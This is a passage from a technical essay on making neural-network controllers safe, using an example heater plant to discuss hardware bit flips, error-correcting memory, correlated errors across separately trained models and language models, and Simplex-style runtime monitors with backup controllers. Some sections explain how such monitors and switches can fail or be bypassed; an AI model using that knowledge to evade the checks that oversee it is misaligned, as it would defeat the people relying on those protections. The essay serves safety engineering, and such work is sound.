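A small network is much easier to analyse. Suppose the heater's network has 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, and a computer can simulate an eight-hour shift in one second. The computer could test all 320,000 single-bit flips in under four days. Testing every pair would take about 1,600 years, so engineers would need a mathematical proof or hardware that catches the flips.

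### What protection recovers

| Protection | What it achieves | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flipped bit in a block of memory and detects two | On one GPU, 3–10% of speed and 6.5% of memory | Some cases of three or more flips in a block, and faults in the processor |
| Limits on the values inside the network | In one image network, cut the share of weights with a harmful bit from 47% to 3% | Often requires training the network again from scratch | Errors within the limits |
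| Protecting the most influential weights | A simulated robot arm completed 60% of its tasks after 100 selected flips, against none after 3 flips without protection | Integrity checks on 3.1% of the weights | Faults in the other weights |
| Running the network on two computers and comparing the results | Detects hardware faults that affect only one of them | At least twice the computing | Anything that both computers share |

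The figures for memory correction come from *GPUHammer*, those for limits on values from Hong and colleagues, and those for selective protection from Gao and colleagues. The choice of weights mattered in the robot experiment. When a random 3% were protected, the arm succeeded only 10% of the time after three selected bit flips. Selective protection also failed on another network design, where the search found other weights to damage.

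*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attack to show that error correction has limits. On four GPU models, the attack produced 387 double flips, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which can pass unnoticed. With error correction switched on, one GPU averaged one unrepairable error an hour. Ordinary faults are far rarer. But each time error correction detected an unrepairable error, the GPU was out of service until someone reset it, so it gave no answer instead of a wrong one.

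That is an improvement only if the plant is safe when the network sends no command. In the example plant, the heater may stay at its last power setting when the network stops. The designers could add a timer that turns the heater off if no new command arrives within, say, three seconds. An aircraft's flight controls can't switch off, so they need another computer to take over.

Duplicated execution is the most general protection against hardware faults, but when two computers disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right. Adding a third allows the faulty one to be outvoted, but requires three times the computing of a single computer. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, note that such redundancy is hard to fit on small devices such as drones. Their two techniques, which use fewer resources,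 doubled the success rate of learned navigation systems under hardware faults and improved flight quality by 39%.

These measures are easy to apply to the heater's controller. Its 10,000 weights take up 40 kilobytes, so each computer could check all of them before every command. By comparison, a robot controller with 7 billion weights needs about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory just for basic check data, according to Gao and colleagues. In a small learned controller, conventional methods can therefore deal with most hardware faults.

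### Wrong outputs from healthy hardware

*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a network that fails without a hardware fault. The network estimates the temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel, which is difficult to measure directly, from coolant flow and the coolant's temperature above the core. Operators would use the estimate to decide how to respond when a pump slows.

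The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated pump failures and tested it on 255 new ones of a similar kind. About 80,000 of its 510,000 estimates (16%) were wrong, meaning they differed from the simulated temperature by more than 10 °C. This error rate is not typical of such networks, because the team was testing a method of catching errors and did not try to build the best possible network. The errors occurred without a flipped bit or a failed sensor, and a second copy of the network would have made the same ones.

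Their method compares each new input and the network's estimate with the nearest examples in the training data, and rejects the estimate if the distance is too large. It rejected every wrong estimate in this test, along with 10.8% of the correct ones. In a test with milder pump failures and cooler fuel, it again rejected every wrong estimate, but also 46% of the correct ones. When the researchers made the temperature sensor drift by 0.1 °C a second during a pump failure, the method accepted 315 estimates, all correct, and rejected 1,310 wrong ones and 376 correct ones.

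These results are good but depend on the filter's settings. When the team tuned the filter to reject as few correct estimates as possible on the training data, it accepted some wrong ones in the test. The plant also needs a fallback for when the filter rejects an estimate, which may happen in the unusual conditions where operators most need an estimate.

The car industry's standard for this type of problem is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though every part works as built. These hazards come from either an insufficient specification, where the designers did not define what the system should do in some situation, or a performance insufficiency, where the system's technical abilities are too limited for the situation. A performance insufficiency leads to harm only when a triggering condition is present, such as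 low sun that dazzles the camera of an automatic braking system.

In the example plant, the cold refill could be a triggering condition. Suppose the training data included only slow temperature changes, and the network responds to the sudden drop by applying full power for too long. The sensors, computer and weights are exactly as the engineers left them. A car controller that behaved like this could still get a perfect score on the hardware metrics in ISO 26262.

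Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, improve the system's response to the ones they find, and then test the system widely enough to argue that the remaining unknown ones pose an acceptable risk. They judge how much risk remains instead of applying a single-failure analysis, which gives a yes or no for each fault on a list.

### Does the criterion miss learned components?

A critic could argue that the single-failure criterion is the wrong tool for learned components:

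1. The criterion assumes the loss of a part.
2. The likeliest dangerous failure of a learned component is a wrong output while all its parts work.
3. Identical copies give the same wrong output.
4. Installing copies therefore satisfies the criterion but protects nothing.

The first premise fairly describes common practice, but the nuclear rules also cover spurious action and control system malfunctions. A network that commands full power at the wrong moment has malfunctioned, whatever the cause. The premise is stronger when the network is part of the protective system, because a training error resembles the design errors that conventional single-failure analysis leaves out.

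There is some evidence for the second premise. Hundreds of random bit flips barely affected the robot arms, while the fuel-temperature network was often wrong without any. But these networks differ and do different jobs, and no one has published failure statistics for a large number of learned controllers in service. Sensor faults could well be more common than either bit flips or network errors, as both 737 MAX accidents began with a false sensor reading. Sensor faults and network errors also overlap, because a faulty sensor can easily give a network an input unlike anything in its training.

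The third premise is true if the copies receive identical inputs. If each copy has its own sensor, the readings will differ slightly, so one copy might receive 178.9 °C and another 179.3 °C. That difference could save the plant if the network is wrong only in a very narrow range of temperatures, but it won't help if the network is wrong about every rapid cooling. Separately trained networks may make different mistakes, but engineers have to measure how different they are.

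Running copies of a network on separate computers protects against hardware faults. Suppose a trip uses a network instead of comparing the temperature with 180 °C, and each computer independently fails on 1 in 1,000 demands because of its hardware. The benefit of using three computers with 2-out-of-3 voting then depends on how often training errors make the network miss an emergency.

| Emergencies missed because of training errors | Total missed per million, one computer | Total missed per million, three computers | Improvement |
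|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,990 | 10,003 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 103 | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 4 | 250 times |

Redundant copies of the network are almost useless if it often misjudges emergencies, and very useful if it almost never does. Engineers can measure the hardware failure rate from experience with similar computers. The rate of errors caused by training is much harder to know, especially if they need to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

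Passing a conventional single-failure analysis is therefore very weak evidence that a protective system made of identical networks will work. This doesn't show that safety rules as a whole fail to cover learned components, because the NRC has separate requirements on shared digital defects and diversity, which identical copies might not satisfy.

### Treating the whole network as one component

The main reply to this argument is that engineers can treat the whole learned controller, with all its copies, as one component instead of analysing its chips and weights. They then assume that it fails in the worst possible way, which means it may send any command at any time and for any length of time. Under that assumption, they don't need to know whether a flipped bit, a strange input or a bad update caused the failure.

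Appendix A gives this approach some support, since one training run that produces the same error in three copies looks like the "single occurrence" in its definition of a single failure. But this reading is stricter than the NRC's.

In the example plant, the worst possible behaviour includes more than full power.

| What the network might do | What the plant then needs |
|---|---|
| Command full power indefinitely | A trip that cuts the power whatever the network commands, and a vessel that withstands the peak temperature |
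| Hold the liquid at 179 °C for months | A vessel, seals and liquid that can tolerate that temperature |
| Turn the heater on and off thousands of times a day | Trip switches that the network does not operate, so that it can't wear them out |
| Flood the plant's data network with messages | Trip circuits that do not depend on that data network |
| Send commands to any device it can reach | No connection through which it could change the trip setting or open a valve |

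The peak temperature is higher than the trip setting. Suppose the trip is set at 180 °C, the heater at full power warms the liquid by 6 °C a minute, and the sensors and trip take 30 seconds to respond. The liquid reaches 183 °C before the power goes off. If the hot heater adds another 4 °C as it cools, the peak is 187 °C. If the vessel is safe only up to 185 °C, the designers must lower the trip setting or limit the heater's power. They cannot rely on the network to reduce the heating as the liquid approaches 180 °C, even if it has always done so.

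The analysts must also assume a single failure in the protective system. The improved trip can tolerate one if the designers have also dealt with the shared sensors. The network and the trip could share other weak points. If a drop in supply voltage could disturb both the network and the trip's sensors, or one laptop could both load new weights and change the trip setting, the worst-case component would include more than the network.

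With this approach, designers don't need to predict what the network will do, but they still need to know how often it goes wrong. Suppose the trip fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. If the network causes one dangerous temperature rise a year, the vessel overheats about once in 10,000 years. If it causes one a day, the vessel overheats about once in 27 years. The design meets the single-fault rule in both cases. Operators should therefore count every trip the network causes, and stop using the network if there are more than the safety analysis assumed.

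The worst-case assumption also does not help a designer who wants to credit the network itself with the shutdown function. The worst thing a shutdown network can do is fail to shut down, and if all its copies form one component, that one failure defeats the function. The plant would then need another way to stop the heating that does not depend on the network, unless the designer can prove that some of the network's worst behaviour is impossible. That proof would again depend on the network's weights and inputs.

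Some plants also can't survive arbitrary commands long enough for a protective system to intervene. The example plant takes minutes to reach a dangerous temperature after a bad command, but an aircraft near the ground may have only a second or two in which to recover. When a protective system can't act in time, designers have to restrict what the controller can command, for example by limiting how far and how fast it can move a control surface.

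## Whether different learned models fail together

Identical copies of a network share every training error, so a designer could train different networks for the same job and treat each as a separate channel. Suppose the example plant's trip uses two such networks, either of which can cut the heater's power. The trip then misses an emergency only if both networks miss it, so the value of the second network depends on how often they fail together.

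### Ways to make networks differ

Designers can vary the networks' random starting weights, architecture (the network's internal layout) or training data, as *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests. They can also give the networks different sensors or tasks.

| What differs | In the example plant | What the networks still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Both have the same design and data but start training from different weights | The data, the simulator, the sensors and the limits of the design |
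| Architecture | One uses only the latest temperatures, the other the past ten minutes | The data, the simulator and the sensors |
| Training data | One learns from plant records, the other from a simulator | The sensors, and any situation missing from both sources |
| Sensor type | One reads temperature, the other pressure | Any situation missing from the data, and conditions that disturb both sensors |
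| Task | One classifies the plant as safe or dangerous, the other predicts the temperature a minute ahead | The sensors, and usually most of the data |

None of these measures helps reliably with an emergency that is missing from all the training data.

Safety researchers were slow to study common-cause failure in learned models. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018, and none focused on defence against it, although researchers had known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs or training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) still lists such inputs among the threats to any group of learned models. They show that separately trained networks can share a weakness, but because they come from deliberate attacks, they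 provide little evidence of how often ordinary inputs cause two networks to fail at once.

### Measuring shared failure

Let A be the event that the first network misses an emergency, and B the event that the second one does. Then

P(both miss) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the share of the first network's misses that the second also misses. If the networks fail independently, this equals the second network's ordinary miss rate, P(B). If the second instead misses half of the emergencies that the first misses, adding it only halves the number of misses, however small P(B) is.

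Many studies report a correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 for independent networks and 1 for networks that always fail together. When both networks have the same error rate p,

P(B | A) = p + ρ(1 − p)

When errors are rare, the probability that the second network fails given that the first has failed is almost equal to ρ, the correlation between their errors, so ρ works much like the beta factor. A correlation of 0.6 means that the second network fails in about 60% of the cases where the first one does.

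### A worked example with handwritten digits

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One network was fully connected, with every unit in a layer feeding every unit in the next. Another was convolutional, which means it detects the same small patterns anywhere in the image. Both were trained on the same 60,000 images.

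The fully connected network misread 1.60% of the test images and the convolutional one 0.42%. Both were right on 98.23%. At least one was therefore right on

98.40% + 99.58% − 98.23% = 99.75%

and both were wrong on the remaining 0.25%, or 25 images. The table compares this pair with a pair of fully connected networks that differ only in the precision of their internal signals.

| Second network | Its ordinary error rate | Its error rate on the 160 images that the first misread | Images both misread | Number expected if independent |
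|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, different precision | 1.51% | 79% | 126 | 2.4 |
| Convolutional | 0.42% | 16% | 25 | 0.7 |

Changing the architecture helped a great deal, but the two networks still failed together about 37 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The convolutional network, the better of the two, misread 42 inputs, and the fully connected network also misread 25 (60%) of them. A designer who started with the convolutional network would therefore gain little by adding the fully connected one.

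Doran and Reif split 60,000 images of digits in half and trained a convolutional network on each half. Adding the two networks' output scores gave the right digit 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images, so using different training data did not help in this experiment.

Digit reading is an easy academic task, and some of the 25 images may show digits so badly written that any classifier would misread them. But Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found much the same with other small image sets. They varied the training data, architecture and starting weights together, and the errors of even their most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. They then retrained groups of up to five networks with an extra penalty for failing together. The penalty could bring the average correlation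 down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate, and the groups fell far short of what independent networks would achieve.

### Detecting objects on the road

Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba, has studied "N-version machine learning", which applies N-version programming to trained models. He measures coverage, the share of cases in which at least one model is right, and certainty, the share in which all of them are. No voting rule can be right more often than the coverage, because when every model is wrong there is no correct answer to choose.

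*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested object detection on images from a driving simulator. The experimenters ran either up to five different networks on images from one camera, or one network on images from up to five cameras placed within 60 cm of the centre. They counted missed objects, wrong labels and false detections as errors.

| Number of versions | Errors shared by all, different networks | Errors shared by all, different cameras | All correct, different networks | All correct, different cameras |
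|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% | 62.8% | 68.7% |

Two versions of the same detector, YOLO, each had an error rate of roughly 19%, but the figures for the pair suggest that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 77% of the time. FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different architectures, had an average error rate of about 20%, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong an estimated 36% of the time. The less similar pair shared far fewer errors, though still nearly twice as many as if their errors were independent. Adding a third YOLO version to the first pair reduced the rate of shared errors only from 14.5% to 13.1%.

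Coverage is an upper limit on what voting can achieve, and actual voting rules did much worse because they have no information about which network is right. Nagao and Machida scored the combined detections from 0 to 1, penalising both missed objects and false detections. The best single network scored 0.588, and a vote among four networks scored 0.609. With five cameras, every voting rule scored below 0.39, whereas the centre camera alone scored 0.522. This comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because the scoring used the objects as they appeared from the centre.

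### What language models add

The largest studies of shared errors concern language models, because public leaderboards hold many models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

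This measure differs from the conditional failure rate because it considers only cases where both models have failed. It matters when a disagreement between the models would alert someone to the error. When both channels of a trip miss an emergency, they give the same output, so there is no disagreement to alert anyone.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often by chance. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions will be both right or both wrong on

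0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. If the observed figure is 91%, half of the possible extra agreement is present:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

In that case, the second model is wrong on 55% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 10% of all questions. Goel and colleagues refined this score to account for which wrong answer a model prefers and how strongly. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not explain most of the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more errors.

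Better models may fail together less often even if one is more likely to fail when the other does. If each model's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while that conditional rate rises from 40% to 60%, the joint error rate falls from 8% to 3%. A designer who wrongly assumes that the better models fail independently would calculate a joint error rate of 0.25% instead of 3%.

Studies from 2026 covered larger groups of models and other tasks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Even with so few shared failures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

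Chen also proves that pairwise figures cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three networks each miss ten emergencies, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. The common miss could be a different emergency for each pair, in which case at least one network always responds, or it could be the same emergency for every pair, in which case all three networks miss it. The pairwise figures are identical in both cases, so a designer with three or more learned channels has to count how often all of them fail together.

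A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

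A different model is still better than a second try with the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared estimates of uncertain quantities on four sets of questions. Error correlations were 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Mistakes in the answer key could make errors look shared, but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

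None of these models controlled a plant. Language models learn from much of the same public text. Two small heater networks trained on separate data might have less in common than language models do, but two trained in the same simulator would have at least as much.

### The case for learned diversity

The best argument that learned channels fail independently is that they can use different sensors. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), radar works well in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. In fog, a camera may miss a real object, while lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may report one that is not there. The paper concludes that the sensors' dangerous errors are probably close to independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if two independent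 sensing channels were each only as good as a human driver, with about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash, both would fail together with a probability of 1 in 2.5 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' failures more efficiently than their other methods did, but not enough to give the full benefits of independence.

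Different sensors can still fail together, especially through faults that occur after the signals leave them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and that a calibration fault can misalign the sensors while each still appears healthy. In the example plant, a data logger that repeats old readings would mislead both a temperature network and a pressure network. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) explains that the capabilities of different sensors also overlap only partly. A radar can back up a camera in detecting a lorry, but not in reading a speed limit.

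Giving the models different questions can also reduce shared failures. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models translated descriptions of programs into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. Using two different formal languages cut these figures to 21.9% and 5.7%.

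Adding a different network can help even if the two networks' failures are not independent. If either network can trip the heater, adding the second cannot increase the number of missed emergencies, provided it does not interfere with the first, though it may add false alarms. In the digit experiment, a system that accepts a digit only when both networks agree rejects 23 of the convolutional network's 42 errors, but also 135 of its correct answers. A plant that can stop safely might accept that trade-off.

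Majority voting can still reduce failures when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting in groups of three nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

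Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared, which was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually poor model but poorly against a misunderstanding that most of the models share.

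### Why independence is hard to prove

Independence is attractive partly because it would greatly reduce testing. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the trip misses no more than 1 emergency in a million. Engineers who test the two networks together need about 3 million realistic emergencies without a joint failure. If the networks are independent, engineers need only show that each misses no more than 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 failure-free tests of each. For self-driving cars, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, in the most favourable case, two independent systems need about 28,700 times less test data than one.

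But the engineers would first have to show that the networks are independent. For two networks with the same miss rate,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each fail with probability p = 1 in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.001 between their failures doubles the joint failure rate compared with independent failures. A correlation of 0.6 makes it about 600 times higher, or roughly 6 in 10,000. To rule out the doubling, the engineers must show that joint failures are rarer than 2 in a million, which takes about 1.5 million joint tests, half the number they had hoped to avoid.

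A safety argument can account for dependence between channels instead of assuming that they fail independently. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends either analysing whether the channels are independent or using a statistical model that includes their dependence. Both approaches need information about joint failures. In most plants, real emergencies are too rare to provide it, and if the same simulator generates both the training data and the tests, the tests will not reveal errors in the simulator.

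### What a designer may claim

Suppose engineers test the example plant's two networks on 100,000 realistic emergencies that neither development team used. Each network misses 100, including 10 that both miss. The second network therefore misses 0.1% of all the emergencies but 10% of those the first network misses.

The measured joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Because this estimate rests on only ten joint failures, its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.7 in 10,000, so the designer can claim that the pair is almost six times better than either network alone. Multiplying the individual rates, which assumes the networks fail independently, would have given a factor of 1,000.

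The claim applies only to the kinds of emergency in the test, occurring in roughly the same proportions, and only until either network changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again after every update. It also warns that buying models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, because the models may share training data or derive from a common base model.

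If the two networks also have separate sensors, computers and power supplies, the designer can claim that the trip still works after any one of these fails. But only one network is then working, so the trip misses 1 emergency in 1,000 until someone repairs the fault.

The designer cannot claim that the shutdown function survives any single error in training or gap in the data, because both networks failed in ten of the test emergencies with all their hardware working. Retraining might fix those ten, but the engineers would need fresh tests to check whether it had made both networks fail in others. To make that claim, the designer has to add another way of cutting the power that works in such emergencies and does not depend on training, such as the original comparison with 180 °C.

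## Independent protection around a learned controller

Engineers can rely on simple equipment, such as the comparison with 180 °C, for the safety functions and leave everything else to the network. The nuclear rules that separate control from protection lead to a similar arrangement. Engineers in aviation and robotics call this arrangement runtime assurance. A monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a simpler trusted one before the system reaches a safety limit.

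### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known form of runtime assurance. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to a 1998 paper and credits the computer scientist Lui Sha with the motto "simplicity to control complexity". *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the design for neural networks.

The designers first define the safe set, which contains every state in which nothing harmful has happened yet. They then choose a backup controller and find its recoverable region, the states from which the backup can keep the system safe if it takes over immediately. This region is smaller than the safe set. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. With deceleration a, stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a). At 4 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 4 metres.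 A rover 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s is still in the safe set, but it is outside the recoverable region because it cannot stop in time.

Let s be the current state, β(s) the backup's command, and f(s, a) the state one time step after command a. The recoverable region R contains no unsafe states and has the property that

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

At each time step, the system then works as follows:

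1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether that command would keep the system inside R for one more step.
3. If it would, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it would not, the switch blocks the command and gives control to the backup.

If the system starts inside R, it stays there, because each step uses either a command the monitor has checked or one from the backup. This holds whatever the network outputs, provided that the monitor receives the true state, f is an accurate model of the plant, and the monitor, switch and backup all work.

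The monitor can make its check by simulating the plant for one step or by calculating every state the plant could reach in that time. It can also use a smaller version of R that leaves a safety margin around the edge. Finding R is usually harder than making this check. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) explain in *Failing with Grace* that control barrier functions, a common method, usually cover only a conservative subset of the states that could be safe. Backward reachability, another common method, can find the exact set but needs much more computation.

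### Returning control to the network

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after taking over. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to return control to the network. The monitor can simulate the network ahead for some time and return control only if the network would not trigger another takeover, or it can wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary. Both rules help prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

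An earlier experiment, described by Sazonov, Del Gobbo and colleagues in *Failure-Free Genetic Algorithm Optimization of a System Controller*, also returned control automatically. A conventional controller protected a simulated pendulum, balanced upright on a cart, while a genetic algorithm tested neural controllers. The algorithm changed these at random, so some were bound to be faulty. Whenever the cart or rod passed a set limit, the conventional controller took over, recentred the cart and handed control to the next candidate. The pendulum did not fall in 50 test runs, and the finished networks held the cart about 49% closer to its target than the conventional controller did.

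The example plant's trip must not return control automatically, because the shutdown function includes keeping the heating stopped. The designers could add an inner layer that switches control of the heater to a PID controller at 170 °C and back to the network below 160 °C. The trip would remain separate and, once triggered, would keep the heater off until an operator reset the trip.

Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor still checks every command afterwards. That holds if the monitor never fails. If the network needs correcting 100 times a day and the monitor fails 1 in 10,000 of those times, it will miss three or four corrections a year.

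Training can make such corrections more or less frequent. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, with a backup to handle unrecoverable commands. In one method, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command with a good one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable command, and the backup then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, the researchers tested each network from 1,000 random starting states. Networks trained with the first method gave an unrecoverable command in every test, while those trained with the second never gave one.

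The task was small and simulated, but both learning algorithms gave the same result. A network trained behind a protective system may never learn to avoid the mistakes the system corrects. The engineers who train the heater's network should therefore penalise every simulated trip.

### Setting the trip temperature

Suppose the example plant has a much more powerful heater than before. The vessel is safe up to 200 °C, and at full power the liquid warms by at most 2 °C per second. The trip takes 2 seconds from sensing the temperature to cutting the power, and heat stored in the heater then raises the liquid by another 6 °C. The highest safe setting is

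limit − (fastest rise × delay) − residual heating = 200 − (2 × 2) − 6 = 190 °C.

At 195 °C and full power, the vessel is undamaged but already outside the recoverable region, because its temperature will peak at 205 °C.

The table shows how this setting changes with the plant. In the second row, a calibration error makes all three sensors read 4 °C low. In the third, the owner has replaced the electric heater with a steam coil, whose valve takes longer to close, so the total delay is 5 seconds. In the fifth, the vessel is half full, so the same heat warms the liquid twice as fast and the residual heating also doubles.

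| Situation | Highest safe setting | Peak with the trip set at 190 °C | Peak with the trip set at 180 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 190 °C | 200 °C | 190 °C |
| All sensors read 4 °C low | 186 °C | 204 °C | 194 °C |
| Steam valve, 5-second delay | 184 °C | 206 °C | 196 °C |
| Low sensors and steam valve | 180 °C | 210 °C | 200 °C |
| Vessel half full | 180 °C | 210 °C | 200 °C |
| Vessel half full and steam valve | 168 °C | 222 °C | 212 °C |

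A setting of 190 °C has no safety margin. The plant's actual setting of 180 °C is low enough for every row except the last. In the last row, the slow valve and the half-full vessel together lower the safe setting by 22 °C, although separately they lower it by only 6 °C and 10 °C. A faster rise does more harm when the delay is longer, so engineers cannot check each change on its own and add up the results.

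If only one sensor reads low, both of the others must reach the trip setting, so the lower of their readings determines when the trip occurs. If healthy sensors can read up to 2 °C low, the designers should allow for that error too and set the trip no higher than 188 °C.

A lower setting also causes more needless stops. At 168 °C, the trip would be only 18 °C above the normal temperature. Designers could not safely avoid these stops by raising the setting when the liquid is warming slowly, because a trip that measures only the past rise must still allow for the fastest possible one. At 0.5 °C per second, the formula gives a setting of 193 °C. If the network switched to full power just below that temperature, the liquid could warm by another 4 °C before the power went off and by 6 °C afterwards, reaching about 203 °C. The monitor can be less strict only if it checks each command before the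 heater receives it.

### The ASTM standard

ASTM, an American standards organisation, published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, extended it to other aircraft. The standard presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the careful development process that aircraft software normally needs. Nagarajan and colleagues, whose team includes FAA and Boeing staff, describe a draft of the second edition.

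| Part in F3269 | What it does | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Runs the system but lacks the usual safety evidence | The neural network |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use them | Circuits that reject impossible sensor readings |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects a recovery function | The comparison with the trip temperature |
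| Switch | Transfers control | The voting circuits' outputs |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Turning off the heater and closing the valves |

Every part except the complex function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. For example, if a network performs a flight-control function that needs level A, the most rigorous aviation level, then the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet level A, but the network need not.

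The draft also has a coverage rule, which requires that every condition in which the network may operate have a monitor that can detect the network's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the network to operate in that condition. In the example plant, the sensors might sit above the liquid when the vessel is nearly empty, so the monitor could not detect overheating. The network should therefore not control the heater until the liquid covers the sensors.

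The monitor can watch the network's commands, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. Watching the commands gives earlier warning but creates a connection through which the network could disturb the monitor. In the draft, the network's output went directly to both the monitor and the switch, and the working group was still discussing whether the input manager should check it first. In the heater's case, without that check, a garbled message from the network could crash the monitor just when the plant needed it.

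### Single faults in the protection

The safety argument now depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so they need their own single-failure analysis. The table is based on a trip setting of 190 °C.

| Fault | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor that the network and monitor share sticks low | The network overheats the vessel, and the monitor has one fewer working channel | Separate sensors for the network, or a fourth shared one |
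| The monitor's computer freezes | No trip signal arrives | A second monitor, and a timer that cuts the power if either stops responding |
| The switch sticks in the network's position | The backup cannot take control | Two switches in series, with separate tests |
| The final actuator, such as a steam valve, jams open | Heating continues whichever controller is in charge | A second valve that the network does not operate |
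| The plant model is wrong, and the residual heating is 12 °C instead of 6 °C | The temperature peaks at 206 °C | Measurements on the real plant, and a lower setting |
| The network can drain the vessel to half full before applying full power | The temperature peaks at 210 °C | A fixed minimum level, or a setting of 180 °C or below |

The first four faults are ordinary component failures, and redundancy can deal with them. In the last two rows, nothing has broken, so a second trip with the same setting would not help. Designers will find the last problem only if they consider the network's commands in combination. An engineer who knew only that the network controlled the heater would think that 2 °C per second was the fastest the temperature could rise.

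Sensor data can also go wrong after leaving the sensors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on 7 October 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from angle-of-attack readings, and that software had no diverse backup. If one program filters the temperature readings for both the network and the trip, an error in it could affect both.

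### A hazard analysis for a neural network pilot

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, examined a hypothetical US flight test in which a neural network flies a jet into formation behind a piloted one. They looked for unsafe commands and their possible causes, including design errors and misunderstandings as well as broken parts.

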